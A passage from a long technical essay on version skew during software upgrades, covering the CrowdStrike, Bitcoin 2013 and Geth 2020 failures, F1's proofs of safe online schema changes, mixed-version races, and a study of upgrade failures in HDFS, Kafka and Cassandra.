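On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's product runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company updates the sensor's code in numbered releases and sends detection rules separately so that it can respond quickly to new attacks.

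Sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024, introduced a new type of rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definition file gave this type 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every rule sent to customers in that time had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there.

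One rule in the July update had a specific criterion in the 21st field. A checking program approved the rule after comparing it with the definition file, which listed 21 fields. When the sensor looked for a 21st value, it read past the end of a list of 20 and crashed Windows.

By the fresh-installation test, the CrowdStrike crash was an ordinary bug that a new rule exposed, closer to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter than to Knight's missed server. CrowdStrike's full analysis indicates that two parts of the same sensor release were mismatched from the start, and that a clean computer with the newest sensor and the newest rules would have crashed too. *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) can suggest version skew between new rules and an old sensor because it describes the mismatch as a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21.

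The repair did have to deal with version skew. CrowdStrike corrected the sensor to supply 21 values, but uncorrected sensors would remain in use until customers updated them. The company therefore also changed the checking program to accept only wildcards in the 21st field, which keeps new rules safe for old sensors. It now releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them.

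### Bitcoin's unwritten limit, 2013

A company can usually decide which version all its servers run, but a blockchain has no owner who can do this. It is a shared ledger, and many independently run computers, called nodes, each keep a copy. Some operators, called miners, add transactions in batches called blocks, and every node checks each new block against the rules. If nodes disagree about whether a block is valid, the chain splits into two branches, and someone may be able to spend the same money once on each. All versions in use must therefore accept exactly the same blocks.

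On March 11, 2013, a miner produced a block that Bitcoin's version 0.8 accepted and many nodes on earlier versions rejected. The earlier versions stored their data with a library called Berkeley DB, which locks each part of the database that it is changing. The developers had to set the maximum number of locks in advance and had chosen 10,000. The block affected more than 5,000 transactions and needed more locks than the limit allowed (*Bitcoin network shaken by blockchain fork*, Bitcoin Magazine, 2013). Version 0.8 had moved to another library, LevelDB, which had no such limit. *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) says the lock setting "implicitly had become a network consensus rule". Version 0.8 removed this unwritten rule without anyone noticing.

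The developers had successfully tested the largest permitted blocks on a separate test network, so nobody suspected that a smaller block could fail. But the number of locks a block needs depends on how many parts of the database it touches, so a smaller block can need more locks than a larger one. Before version 0.7, unmodified mining software kept its own blocks to 500,000 bytes, which helped to hide the lock limit. Version 0.7 made that size adjustable, and miners were encouraged to raise it in the week before the split.

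A year earlier, a developer had warned in the bug report *Large blockchain re-orgs can fail* (2012) that the database ran out of locks when a node switched from one long branch to another. The report proposed allowing more locks and breaking the switch into smaller steps. Gregory Maxwell, another Bitcoin developer, could not reproduce the failure. The report treated the shortage as a problem with switching branches, and apparently no one realized that it also restricted which blocks a node could accept.

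Nodes follow the branch with the most mining work behind it. The 0.8 branch had about 60% of the mining power, and old nodes could not accept it however long it grew, so the split would not have ended on its own. In the notation for schemas, L(0.7) was roughly a proper subset of L(0.8), so returning to 0.7 could reunite the network, while moving to 0.8 would work only if every operator upgraded. Two large mining pools, BTC Guild and Slush, went back to 0.7 at considerable cost to themselves. This gave the old branch the majority of mining power, and once it overtook the other branch, the 0.8 nodes switched to it automatically because they accepted all its blocks. Exchanges suspended deposits in the meantime. At least one large double spend succeeded, by someone testing whether it was possible.

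Narayanan (2015), in *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, credits the quick recovery to centralised decision-making, which is awkward for a system designed to be decentralised. The developers also acted before they fully understood the fault. In the mailing-list thread that began with Wuille's *Warning* (2013), the developer Mike Hearn was still asking eight hours later whether only some 0.7 nodes had run out of locks.

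Version skew caused this split, but the old version alone was not safe either. Andresen points out that nodes all running version 0.7.2 could in theory have disagreed with one another, because the number of locks a block needs depends on how each node has arranged its database file.

Bitcoin's developers then turned the accidental limit into an explicit, temporary rule. Version 0.8.1 rejected blocks that would probably need more than 10,000 locks and limited the blocks it created to 500,000 bytes. The rule was to last two months, while the developers sent alerts to anyone on older versions and offered a patch that raised the number of locks to 537,000. In *Fixes for 0.8.1 release*, Andresen (gavinandresen, 2013) weighed the risk that too low a limit on block size would delay transactions for two months against "coddling" operators who would not upgrade. On August 16, 2013, five months after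 the split, the network accepted a block that unpatched nodes could not process, so those nodes could no longer follow the chain.

### Ethereum's silent fix, 2020

Several independent teams each write their own software for Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs. Geth is the most widely used implementation. In November 2019, Geth 1.9.7 introduced a bug that let later steps overwrite its copy of data that one program had returned to another. A carefully built transaction would then give a different result on Geth than on other teams' software.

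John Youngseok Yang reported the bug on July 15, 2020, and the Geth team fixed it five days later in version 1.9.17 without announcing what it had fixed, according to *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem* by team lead Péter Szilágyi (karalabe, 2020). The new release once again matched Ethereum's written rules and the other teams' software, but it no longer matched Geth's own earlier releases. The bug affected versions 1.9.7 to 1.9.16 (Ethereum Foundation, *Geth security release*, 2020).

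The difference stayed hidden until November 11, 2020, when a transaction triggered it and nodes on the affected releases split off from the rest. CoinDesk traced the transaction to Optimism, a project building on Ethereum. The nodes that split off included those of Infura, which gives application developers access to Ethereum so that they don't have to run their own nodes. The wallet MetaMask and financial applications such as Uniswap and Compound failed along with Infura, and exchanges halted withdrawals, as FullyCrypto reported.

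Infura was also running a mix of versions. Several of its components were fixed at older releases, including 1.9.9 and 1.9.13, while those on 1.9.19 or later kept working, according to Infura's *ETH1 Mainnet API service degradation* (2020). CoinMarketCap's *Ethereum's Infura-iating Outage Revives Decentralization Concerns* reports that Infura had stayed on the older releases because earlier updates had brought bugs. That is ordinary caution, and it would have been sensible if Infura had known that the newer release differed in what it computed.

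This was a semantic mismatch, since both versions could read and run the transaction. Nodes detected it immediately because every Ethereum block includes a fingerprint of the ledger's state after the block's transactions, and a node that computes a different fingerprint rejects the block. go-ethereum's *Minority split 2021-08-27 post mortem* (2021) describes a later split with the same mechanism. Knight had no similar check to compare the two meanings of its flag. Checking results can detect a disagreement about meaning even when neither system has information about the other's version, but it requires computing the result twice.

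### Upgrades among independent operators

Szilágyi still considered the silence "the right call". He argued that a company can patch all its servers before it tells anyone about a security hole, but Ethereum's operators take weeks or months to upgrade, and an announcement would show attackers where to look. Most nodes had upgraded by November, and the network as a whole survived.

A second bug the following year somewhat supports his fear. Geth's developers received a report on August 17, 2021, and announced the next day that a security release was coming. They published version 1.10.8 on August 24, and the chain split on August 27. Operators had three days to upgrade after the openly announced fix, compared with 114 after the silent one, and the chain split both times. Operators in 2021 at least knew that they had to hurry, whereas Infura had no such signal in 2020.

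Other developers replied beneath Szilágyi's post-mortem that secrecy and openness were not the only options:

- A commenter named dankrad suggested marking a later release as critical, a week or two after the fix, without revealing which bug was involved. He also objected that a team cannot tell operators that old versions are fine and then rely on silent fixes.
- Maxwell described a procedure from Bitcoin. The developers first release a version that does not pass on or mine the dangerous transactions, then get the network to forbid them, and only then correct the behaviour and publish the details. Old software stays compatible throughout.
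- Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, answered that this does not carry over to Ethereum, where a node cannot safely tell in advance whether a transaction will trigger a bug.
- A developer of the cryptocurrency Zcash, daira, explained that each release of its software shuts itself down about 16 weeks after publication, so the team knows when the last faulty copy will be gone.

The Zcash rule would probably have prevented the Ethereum split. The last affected Geth release came out before July 20, so with a 16-week limit every affected copy would have stopped by about November 9, only two days before the transaction. However, an operator who forgets to upgrade is certain to lose service under the Zcash rule, whereas under Geth's policy the operator only runs a risk.

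Private warnings to large operators might also have reached Infura in time. CoinDesk reported that Szilágyi and another developer, Micah Zoltu, opposed a notification list. Zoltu thought it would favour some projects over others, and Szilágyi thought that every disclosure creates a weak point. The disagreement has no obvious technical solution, because a message that helps an operator upgrade also helps an attacker.

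### Time to find the cause

| Failure | Versions that met | What they disagreed about | Time to find the cause | Time to restore most service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, second outage | Old host agent, plugin for the new one | How the two work together | Under 1 hour | About 5 hours |
| CrowdStrike | Sensor 7.11 or later, new rule | 20 or 21 input fields | Apparently the same day | 10 days for about 99% of sensors |
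| Cloudflare | Changed database, unchanged query | Which databases a query covers | 2 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |
| Bitcoin | 0.8, and 0.7 or earlier | Which blocks are valid | Still partly unclear after 8 hours | Not stated |
| Ethereum, at Infura | Geth 1.9.9 and 1.9.13, and 1.9.17 or later | The result of one transaction | 1 hour 35 minutes | 6½ hours |

Azure's engineers found the cause quickly, probably because they had just sent out the faulty package themselves. At Cloudflare, the first errors appeared 23 minutes after the database change, and the team began by investigating a storage service whose errors were only a symptom. Infura had changed nothing that morning, and reviewing its own recent changes would not have helped, because the relevant difference was an upgrade it had not made. Its log records the first notice at 08:12 UTC and the cause at 09:47.

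### The outages of November 2026

Several large outages came close together in November 2026, and none of the published explanations involves a version mismatch. The largest hit Microsoft's e-mail service, Exchange Online, on November 12 and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*). Microsoft traced it to a July update to its network gateway servers. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed its load tests because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where the update's defect is milder. When traffic rose and capacity fell, over 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding within two hours.

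The July update had been running worldwide for more than three months, so this was a latent bug in a settled version. Microsoft's usual rollback method for recent changes could not quickly undo one that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour.

The same week, a router fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). United Airlines lost several applications for 30 minutes, and a classified network of the National Security Agency went down for reasons that officials did not specify. The public explanations of the United and NSA outages don't give enough detail to tell whether version skew was involved. The US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the outages to companies patching software on a much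 larger scale than before, as AI models find thousands of vulnerabilities. If he is right, periods when systems run mixed versions are also becoming more frequent.

### Bias in published post-mortems

Operators write post-mortems about failures their customers noticed. A mismatch that quietly corrupts a few records, or is never triggered, usually leaves no public document. Szilágyi wrote that Geth's developers had fixed a number of bugs of this kind over the years without publishing them. According to daira, Zcash also had a few accidental rule changes that expired before anyone triggered them. Each of these created a mismatch between two releases, as the 2020 fix did, so published cases cannot show how often version skew occurs or what share of it does harm.

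People who write post-mortems also have a stake in the conclusions. Szilágyi was defending his own team's decision, and CrowdStrike's short summary omits that the sensor had not matched its own definition file since February. Some operators publish very little at first. The software developer and blogger Willison called OpenAI's first explanation for withdrawing a ChatGPT update "relatively thin", and the company later published a much longer one.

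Accounts of these incidents contain errors and change over time. Cloudflare's post dates the start of its outage to 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another. Redmond noticed that one of Microsoft's timings for the 2026 outage put the start at 10:05 GMT, more than six hours too early. Microsoft's preliminary report blamed part of the gateway's missing capacity on an unrelated issue from the day before, but its final *Post Incident Report* (2026) refers to planned maintenance. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the final report replaced the preliminary one after five days. *BIP 50*, a guide on the website Learn Bitcoin, notes that parts of the Bitcoin post-mortem date from a revision in February 2016 and that a few details differ from the chat log from the night of the incident.

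That correction was possible because Bitcoin's developers worked in public. Outsiders can compare the post-mortem with the chat log, the mailing list and the chain itself. For Ethereum, they can compare Szilágyi's account with Infura's incident log. For the Azure and Cloudflare outages, only the operator has the internal records, so readers have to rely on its account of which versions were running where.

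## Proofs from database research: when two versions can safely share data

In 2013, Rae and colleagues proved which pairs of versions can run side by side without corrupting data in a database whose servers all share one data store. Many routine changes are unsafe in a single step, but they become safe when engineers split them into smaller steps and no server is ever more than one step behind the newest.

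### Hundreds of servers and no common switch

The proofs concern F1, the database behind AdWords, Google's advertising business. When Rae and colleagues measured its performance, F1 had about 1,500 servers in five data centres. The servers turned users' requests into reads and writes on Spanner, Google's worldwide data store. Every server could reach all the data and kept a copy of the schema in memory to interpret it. Google's teams changed the schema several times a week. Downtime cost revenue directly, so they could not stop the service or lock part of the data during a change.

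F1 also had no reliable list of the servers running at any moment, so nobody could switch them all to a new schema at the same instant or check whether each one had switched.

Such a list might not be enough. Borrill (2026) argues in *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* that machines can switch at the same time only if they have common knowledge. Each machine needs confirmation that the others received the order, then confirmation that they received the confirmation, and so on without end. If messages can be delayed or lost, the sender of the last one can't be sure it arrived. The argument assumes that the machines share no clock. Spanner's schema changes avoid the problem by using synchronised clocks and a full list of servers.

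The odds are poor even without the logic. If each of 1,500 servers independently has a 99.9% chance of loading a new schema on time, the chance that all of them do is 0.999^1500, or about 22%. Borrill applies the same formula to saving the state of large AI training runs. (He adds that correlated failures would make things worse, which seems to be the wrong way round, since machines that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together.)

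### A deleted row that comes back

F1 stored each row as a set of key–value pairs in Spanner. Rae and colleagues illustrate this with a small table of people, in which one row takes three pairs:

- Example.John.Doe.exists (no value)
- Example.John.Doe.age = 24
- Example.John.Doe.phone_number = 555-123-4567

Suppose the new schema adds an index on age. An index is a second, sorted list that lets a server find rows without reading the whole table. Each row now needs a fourth pair, say Example.by_age.24.John.Doe. While some servers have the new schema and others the old one, the following can happen:

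1. A server on the new schema inserts John Doe and writes all four pairs.
2. A server on the old schema deletes John Doe. Its schema lists no index, so it removes the three pairs it has a definition for and leaves the fourth.
3. Later, someone asks for the names of everyone aged 24. A server on the new schema answers from the index alone, which is faster than opening the rows, and returns John Doe.

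Both servers followed their own schema correctly, but the stray entry outlasts the upgrade, because no later step removes it.

### What counts as a safe change

Rae and colleagues call a database consistent with a schema when it holds everything the schema requires and nothing the schema does not provide for. They write this as d ⊨ S, where d is the stored data and S is the schema. Data can be inconsistent in two ways. Orphan data are pairs that should not be there, such as John Doe's index entry. An integrity anomaly is a required pair that is missing, or a pair that breaks a rule such as "no two customers may share an e-mail address".

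A change from schema S1 to schema S2 is consistency-preserving if, for every database d that is consistent with both,

- any operation by a server on S1 leaves d consistent with S2, and
- any operation by a server on S2 leaves d consistent with S1.

The operations are insert, update, delete and query. The second condition matters even though S1 is about to disappear, because a server on S1 is only guaranteed to work correctly on data that fit S1. Once the data contain something that S1 does not provide for, an old server can do damage that remains after S1 is gone, as it did when it deleted John Doe.

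### Why an index cannot arrive in one step

A single counterexample proves that a change is unsafe. An empty table is consistent with both the schema that has the index and the schema that lacks it. If a server on the new schema inserts a row and its index entry, the data are no longer consistent with the old schema, which doesn't provide for that entry, so the change fails the definition. The deletion in the John Doe example only makes the damage permanent.

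The problem arises even when the table starts empty, so old rows that lack index entries are not its cause. Those rows are a further problem, as are rows that old servers insert during the upgrade. Neither has an index entry, so a search through the index misses them. The same kind of counterexample works for adding a table or column, and for dropping a table, column or index in one step.

### Four states for one index

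Rae and colleagues' remedy is to separate the right to delete index entries from the right to create them, and both from the right to read them. An index passes through four states:

- Absent: the schema does not list the index.
- Delete-only: servers remove an entry when its row goes away, but never create one. If John Doe turns 25, a server removes the entry for 24 and adds nothing for 25.
- Write-only: servers create, change and remove entries as normal, but do not use the index to answer queries.
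- Public: servers use the index for everything.

Between the write-only and public states, a background job called the backfill creates the missing entries for existing rows. For each pair of states that can occur together, the proof checks whether one server might create an entry that the other would leave behind, or omit an entry that the other relies on.

| States in use together | What can happen | Safe? |
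|---|---|---|
| Absent and delete-only | Nobody creates entries and nobody reads them | Yes |
| Delete-only and write-only | Some new rows lack entries, but nobody reads the index; both kinds of server remove entries with their rows | Yes |
| Write-only and public, after the backfill | Every server maintains the index, and it is complete | Yes |
| Absent and write-only | One server creates an entry, and the other deletes the row without it | No, orphan data |
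| Delete-only and public | One server inserts a row without an entry, and the other misses the row in a search | No, integrity anomaly |
| Absent and public | Both of these | No |

The three safe pairs are the neighbouring states in the sequence, which is why neither middle state can be left out. Without delete-only, absent servers would run alongside write-only ones and leave orphaned index entries. Without write-only, the index could never become complete, because some servers would always be inserting rows without index entries.

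The backfill has to wait until every server has reached write-only. If it started earlier, a delete-only server could insert a row into a part of the table that the backfill had already covered, and that row would never get an index entry. F1's backfill also has to work while users change the data. It scans a snapshot of the table and skips any row that a user has changed since, because the user's write has already updated the index.

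Other changes need fewer states. An optional column can go from delete-only straight to public, because missing values are allowed and nothing needs backfilling. A uniqueness rule skips delete-only, because it has no pairs of its own to clean up. Servers first enforce the rule on new writes, then a job verifies the existing data, and queries may rely on the rule only after that.

Rae and colleagues developed the formal model after they had begun changing schemas in production. Using it, they found two subtle bugs in the running system and showed that some changes they had not yet implemented would be safe.

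### Two versions at a time

The states in the table keep data safe only if no two servers use schemas two steps apart at the same time. F1 enforces this with leases. A server may use its copy of the schema for a fixed period, typically several minutes, and has to renew the lease by re-reading the schema from a known location in Spanner. A server that cannot renew its lease shuts itself down. Administrators' tools publish at most one new schema per lease period.

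Suppose a lease lasts five minutes and schema 2 appears at noon. By 12:05, every server has either loaded schema 2 or lost the ability to commit changes, so schema 3 can safely follow at 12:06. The remaining risk is that a server on schema 1 sends a write at 12:01 that gets stuck in the network and arrives at 12:08, when other servers are already using schema 3. F1 therefore attaches a deadline to each write, and Spanner will not commit the write after the deadline passes. Rae and colleagues call this write fencing.

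Leases work without a list of servers or a reply from any of them. They work even if a server has crashed or can't be reached, because its permission expires on its own. Rae and colleagues note that publishing k schemas per lease period would allow k + 1 versions at once, but they allowed only two because more would have made correctness much harder to reason about.

CockroachDB, a commercial distributed database, builds on F1's design and grants the rights to delete, write and read one after another. Cockroach Labs' *How online schema changes are possible in CockroachDB* (2023) explains that servers get new leases only on the latest schema, and that only leases on the two latest schemas are valid. CockroachDB announces each new schema to all servers, which then give up their old leases early. If an unhealthy server does not, the change waits for its lease to expire.

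These guarantees take time to provide. An F1 change that needed no backfill took 10 to 20 minutes. Over 19 schema changes in about ten weeks, the median write took 179 milliseconds during a change, compared with 107 otherwise, while the median query was only 3.5% slower. The backfill can take much longer on a large table. Zeng, Li and colleagues (*SLSM*, 2024) object that new features have to wait for it. Their method opens the new schema immediately and moves each row from the old table to the new one when a request first needs it, while a background job moves the rest. They report a performance gain of more than 40% over existing methods. No row is ever in both tables, so the two schemas do not share data, but the application's queries have to be ready for the new schema from the start.

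### Rollback one step at a time

The definition of a consistency-preserving change is symmetric in S1 and S2, so a change from S1 to S2 is safe exactly when the reverse change is safe. If engineers run into trouble while servers are moving from delete-only to write-only, they can send the servers back to delete-only, even with both versions still running.

A rollback can be unsafe even if every step of the upgrade was safe, because the symmetry covers one step and reinstalling the version from before the whole upgrade reverses several at once. If an index is public on every server and the team returns half of them to the schema without it, the effect is the same as dropping the index in one step. The restored servers insert rows without adding index entries and delete rows without removing their entries, while the other servers still use the index to answer queries.

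A schema change can be safely undone by running the same sequence in reverse. Servers stop reading the index, then stop creating entries. Once all of them are in the delete-only state, a job purges the remaining entries, and the index is removed from the schema only after that. CockroachDB drops an index in this order. The reverse sequence restores the schema but not necessarily the data, because a team that drops a column, purges it and then adds it back gets an empty column.

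### Two versions that check different locks

Changing an index affects which key-value pairs exist. Rae and colleagues also consider a change in which the data look the same under both versions and only the locking convention differs. F1 prevents conflicting edits with locks that record when a value last changed. A program that reads a value also reads the lock's timestamp, and F1 accepts its later write only if the timestamp is still the same. The schema determines which lock covers which column, and administrators can change this.

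Suppose an advertiser's budget is $100 and the new schema moves it from lock L1 to lock L2. One program reads $100 through a server on the old schema and prepares to add $10. Another sets the budget to $200 through a server on the new schema, updating only L2. The first program then submits $110. Its server checks L1, finds no change and accepts the write, so the $110 overwrites the $200 without an error.

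The remedy is an intermediate schema under which every write checks and updates both locks. This is not enough by itself, because F1 lets a transaction start under one schema and finish two schemas later. A transaction could read under L1 alone, write under L2 alone, and miss a change recorded only in L1. Before removing L1, F1 therefore runs a job that copies the newer of the two timestamps to L2 in every row.

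### Reusing a flag safely

These proofs don't cover a reused flag if nobody declares the change. In the web shop, the field "review" looks the same in both schemas, so by Rae and colleagues' definition nothing has changed and every operation is safe. The proofs apply only if the new meaning has its own name.

The shop can do this with a temporary field, "hold", which has the new meaning, so "yes" marks a suspicious order. Each release covers both programs, and the next starts only after every machine has the current one.

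| Release | Order program writes | Shipping program obeys | Job before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | "review" (old meaning) | "review" | None |
| 1 | "review" (old meaning) and "hold" | "review" | Set "hold" on all stored orders |
| 2 | "review" (old meaning) and "hold" | "hold" | None |
| 3 | "hold" | "hold" | Delete all stored "review" values |
| 4 | "hold" and "review" (new meaning) | "hold" | Set "review" on all stored orders |
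| 5 | "hold" and "review" (new meaning) | "review" | None |
| 6 | "review" (new meaning) | "review" | Delete "hold" |

In each pair of neighbouring releases, the order program writes the field that the shipping program acts on, and both give it the same meaning. The current programs must also work when an order contains an extra field they do not use. The old meaning ends with release 3. From then on, no working program should write "review", so a new order with any value in that field shows that an outdated program is still running. A team that went straight from release 2 to release 4 would lose this check, because old and new values look alike.

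By release 3, the shop already has what it wanted under the name "hold". The last three releases only bring back the old name, so it is usually better to give a new meaning a new name and leave the old name retired. Engineers call the first half of the sequence, which adds the new form before removing the old one, an expand-and-contract release.

Knight Capital did not confirm that all eight servers were up to date before it reused the flag. In F1's terms, the eighth server was still two steps behind, and it had no lease that would expire and stop it.

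Confirmation has to include messages still waiting for delivery. In an experiment by Kim and Kang, an AI model wrote tool calls that left out the recipient, and an update changed the default recipient while the calls awaited permission. All 12 calls took effect under the new default. The shop would have the same problem if the team moved on while old "yes" values were still in the queue. F1 handles this case with write deadlines, which make an old write expire before its schema is two versions out of date.

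### Mixed-version races between separately owned systems

Google could impose leases because it ran every F1 server, but many services depend on machines that belong to someone else, most commonly the one running the user's browser. A web page contains code that calls the site's servers while the user works, and during a rolling upgrade the page and the server may come from different versions. Dumitraş, in *Dependable, Online Upgrades in Distributed Systems*, calls the resulting errors mixed-version races because the outcome depends on which version handles a message first. His examples come from upgrades at Facebook and eBay.

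One of the races arises when developers move a task from the server to the page. Take a 10% discount on a $100 order, which the old server applies and the new page applies instead:

| Page | Server | Discount applied by | Price charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Server | $90 |
| New | New | Page | $90 |
| New | Old | Both | $81 |
| Old | New | Neither | $100 |

Nothing in the messages is malformed, so neither side reports an error.

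In 2009, Facebook released new code to all its front-end servers once a week. David Reiss, a Facebook engineer, described a related race at a workshop that October. A user's browser loads a new page from an upgraded server, and the page then calls a server that still runs the old code and may have no function to answer the call. Reiss asked the audience how a site could give browsers a consistent environment while running two or more versions of its servers. Dumitraş, Neamtiu and Tilevich write in *Report on the Second ACM Workshop on Hot Topics in Software Upgrades* that nobody had an answer, and that Facebook's director of engineering considered such inconsistencies the company's biggest problem at the time. Facebook's databases caused far less trouble, because most changes to them only added columns or tables.

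Dumitraş prefers to avoid mixed versions entirely. His system, Imago, installs the new version on separate machines, tests it there under working conditions and then moves all clients over in one step, so that they never reach a mix of the two. The owner has to pay for two sets of machines during the upgrade and has to control every part of the system.

*To Upgrade or Not to Upgrade* (Dumitraş, Narasimhan and Tilevich, 2010) considers existing techniques inadequate to prevent races between versions when no one controls the whole system. As a last resort, it offers a formal model with which administrators can compare the risk of upgrading online with the risk of delaying or cancelling the upgrade. An administrator can use the model to find that waiting is less risky, which is a weaker result than Rae and colleagues' proof that the data will not be corrupted.

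### What the proofs take for granted

Rae and colleagues' guarantee is as strong as its conditions, and some of these are easy to miss:

- Every difference between versions appears in a declared schema. The proofs compare schemas, so a change in what a value means, or in a timeout, is outside them unless someone writes it into the schema.
- The operations are known in advance and each one works correctly under its own schema. The proofs consider four, and can therefore go through the possibilities one by one. An ordinary bug in the code for deleting rows would void the result.
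- At most two versions are live, and they are neighbours. F1's leases and write deadlines make this true, but they need a store that can refuse a late write.
- All the data are in the shared store. A report that someone exported last week, or a page open in a browser, can still carry the old convention.
- The application can cope with the new schema. F1 does not rewrite queries, so a program that asks for a dropped column fails even if the column was dropped in the correct order.

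An AI agent that learns its tools from descriptions in ordinary language strains the first two conditions in particular.

The proofs are short arguments in prose. Rae and colleagues work through the case of an index, say that the reasoning for columns and tables is the same, and omit the proof for constraints to save space. More recent work has stricter proofs for a related problem, copying rows out of a live database while following its log of changes. *Generalized DBLog* (2026) distinguishes its machine-checked proof from a computer search through small cases, with up to three keys and four events, which it classes as bounded evidence. *Extending DBLog-Based Incremental Snapshots to Handle Orphan Rows in CDC Pipelines* (2026) has its main results checked in two separate proof programs, Isabelle/HOL and Lean. It proves that its method never deletes a live row and never writes a wrong value,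 whatever order the events arrive in across different keys. The proof requires the source and the copy to keep a fixed schema throughout, so it would not cover a team that changed the schema during the copying.

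## Studies and tests of upgrade failures

Few teams have a proof like F1's for their upgrades. Zhang and colleagues analysed 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used open-source systems that store or process data across many machines. In 77 (63%), the format or meaning of shared data differed between two versions. Ordinary tests rarely reveal such failures, but most occur reliably when neighbouring versions run on a few machines, either side by side or one after the other.

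### How the researchers chose the 123 failures

Zhang and colleagues searched public bug trackers for the word "upgrade", which had to appear in the title of reports from before 2018 but could appear anywhere in later ones. They kept only bugs that developers had accepted as valid and resolved. They then drew reports at random, one system at a time, and discarded those in which the new version would have failed on its own. At least two people examined each failure independently.

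The sample is uneven because four of the systems ran out of candidate failures. The database Cassandra accounts for 44 failures and the file system HDFS for 38, together two-thirds of the total. The other systems are HBase (13), Mesos (8), YARN (8), Kafka (7), ZooKeeper (4) and MapReduce (1).

The sample cannot show how common upgrade failures are. It leaves out any report that does not contain the word "upgrade", and any failure that an operator solved by rolling back without telling the developers. Zhang and colleagues also tried searching for "update", but it produced too many irrelevant reports. The sample probably also overrepresents failures that developers could reproduce, because it includes only resolved bugs. Closed commercial systems may fail differently.

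### Severity and time of discovery

Of the 123 failures, 82 (67%) were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In an earlier study of 198 randomly sampled failures, on which two of the same researchers worked, the figure was 24%. The two samples cover different mixes of systems, so this comparison is rough. The priorities that developers assigned to bugs in the same trackers allow a firmer comparison. Outside Cassandra, which uses its own priority scale, 38% of upgrade failures had the highest priority, compared with 10% of other bugs. In Cassandra the figures were 18% and 6%.

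Thirty-four failures brought down the whole cluster. These systems normally keep a standby machine that takes over if the master crashes, but in five cases the standby hit the same fault and crashed too. Spare machines offer little protection when they all have to read the same incompatible data.

Another 20 failures caused data loss or corruption, sometimes after a delay. In one HDFS case, the new version loaded an old snapshot of the file system but did not fill in an internal index of the files. It later saved a new snapshot from that incomplete state. The next time it tried to load the file system, all the files were gone.

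Most failures came to light late. Among the 112 reports that named the versions involved, 70 were filed after the new version's release and only 42 before it. (This is also 63%, by coincidence.)

### What the versions disagreed about

About 60% of the 77 mismatches were in stored data and 40% were in messages between machines. A full-stop upgrade, which shuts down the whole service, prevents only the second kind, so it would not have prevented most of these failures.

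Zhang and colleagues classed 50 of the mismatches as syntax and 27 as semantics. In 17 of the syntax cases, developers had not expected the other version's format and had written no code to read it. In another 24, nearly half of the syntax cases, they had expected it and written conversion code, but the code had a bug.

The usual defence is a version number in every file and message, which the reader checks before it interprets the rest. Incomplete checks of this kind caused 16 of the 27 semantic failures. The number is only useful if both sides agree on what it implies, and there are several ways to get that wrong:

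- Kafka's developers changed a data format and forgot to change its number.
- HDFS's developers raised the number on version 0.20's snapshots from 19 to 31. Later versions took any number above 24 to mean that the snapshot was compressed. These snapshots were not, so they could not be loaded.
- In Cassandra, a machine could receive a message before it had learned the sender's version. It then treated an upgraded machine as an old one and began an exchange that is forbidden during rolling upgrades.

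Zhang and colleagues recommend attaching the version number to every message that may pass between different versions, and defining each number by an explicit list of features. Software reading a snapshot then looks up whether it is compressed instead of inferring this from how high the number is.

### HDFS-15624: a new entry in the middle of a list

HDFS can limit how much space a directory uses on each type of storage. The types form a list, sorted from fastest to slowest, and the software saves a type as its position in the list. When developers added NVDIMM, a kind of memory that keeps its contents without power, they inserted it according to its speed. Every slower type moved down by one. In simplified form:

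| Stored number | Old version reads | New version reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | RAM | RAM |
| 1 | SSD | NVDIMM |
| 2 | Disk | SSD |
| 3 | Archive | Disk |
| 4 | Nothing | Archive |

An administrator's limit for disks, stored as 2, would now apply to SSDs. According to the bug report, Apache's *HDFS-15624*, such limits may be invalid after an upgrade. The Apache Software Foundation hosts HDFS, Kafka and the other systems in the study. Some developers avoid the problem by leaving spare positions in the list for later additions.

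Zhang and colleagues count this as a syntax mismatch because the encoding changed, but the new version reads a 2 without any error, as it would in a semantic mismatch. Only a number beyond the end of the old list would be unreadable. The split of 50 to 27 may therefore understate how many mismatches can pass unnoticed.

According to Apache's *HDFS-15600*, an existing single-version test of storage limits began to fail because the new type had been added in the middle of the list. In a message in Mail Archive's *Applying NVDIMM storage media to HDFS*, a developer explained that he had not been aware of the failures in several earlier test runs. According to a comment in the code, the list was sorted by speed, but the comment did not specify that positions were fixed. He thought the test failed only because it depended on positions, but every stored limit depended on them too.

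The repair itself then needed fixing. Developers had given the new storage type a layout number, −66, so that HDFS could tell whether stored data might contain it. According to Apache's *Rework HDFS-15624 Fix the SetQuotaByStorageTypeOp problem after updating hadoop*, another fix had used the same number for an unrelated change to snapshots.

### KAFKA-7403: two readings of "default"

Programs that read messages from Kafka save a bookmark, called an offset, so they can resume where they stopped. The server deletes old offsets after a time. Apache's *KIP-211 Revise Expiration Semantics of Consumer Group Offsets* describes the older rules, under which the server calculated an expiry time for each offset when it arrived. A program could request a retention time, and if it left the field at "default", the server used its own setting.

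Kafka 2.1 changed these rules, and on its servers the same "default" meant that no expiry time was needed, so a valid request from a 0.11 client led to the failure described earlier.

Apache's *KAFKA-8069* describes a less visible problem caused by the same change to expiry. During a rolling upgrade, a server can run the 2.1 software while still using the older protocol to communicate with other servers. A server in that state deleted saved bookmarks much too early when it reloaded them. A program that has lost its bookmark usually has to start from the oldest or the newest available message, so it either repeats work or misses data, and the server may not report an error in either case.

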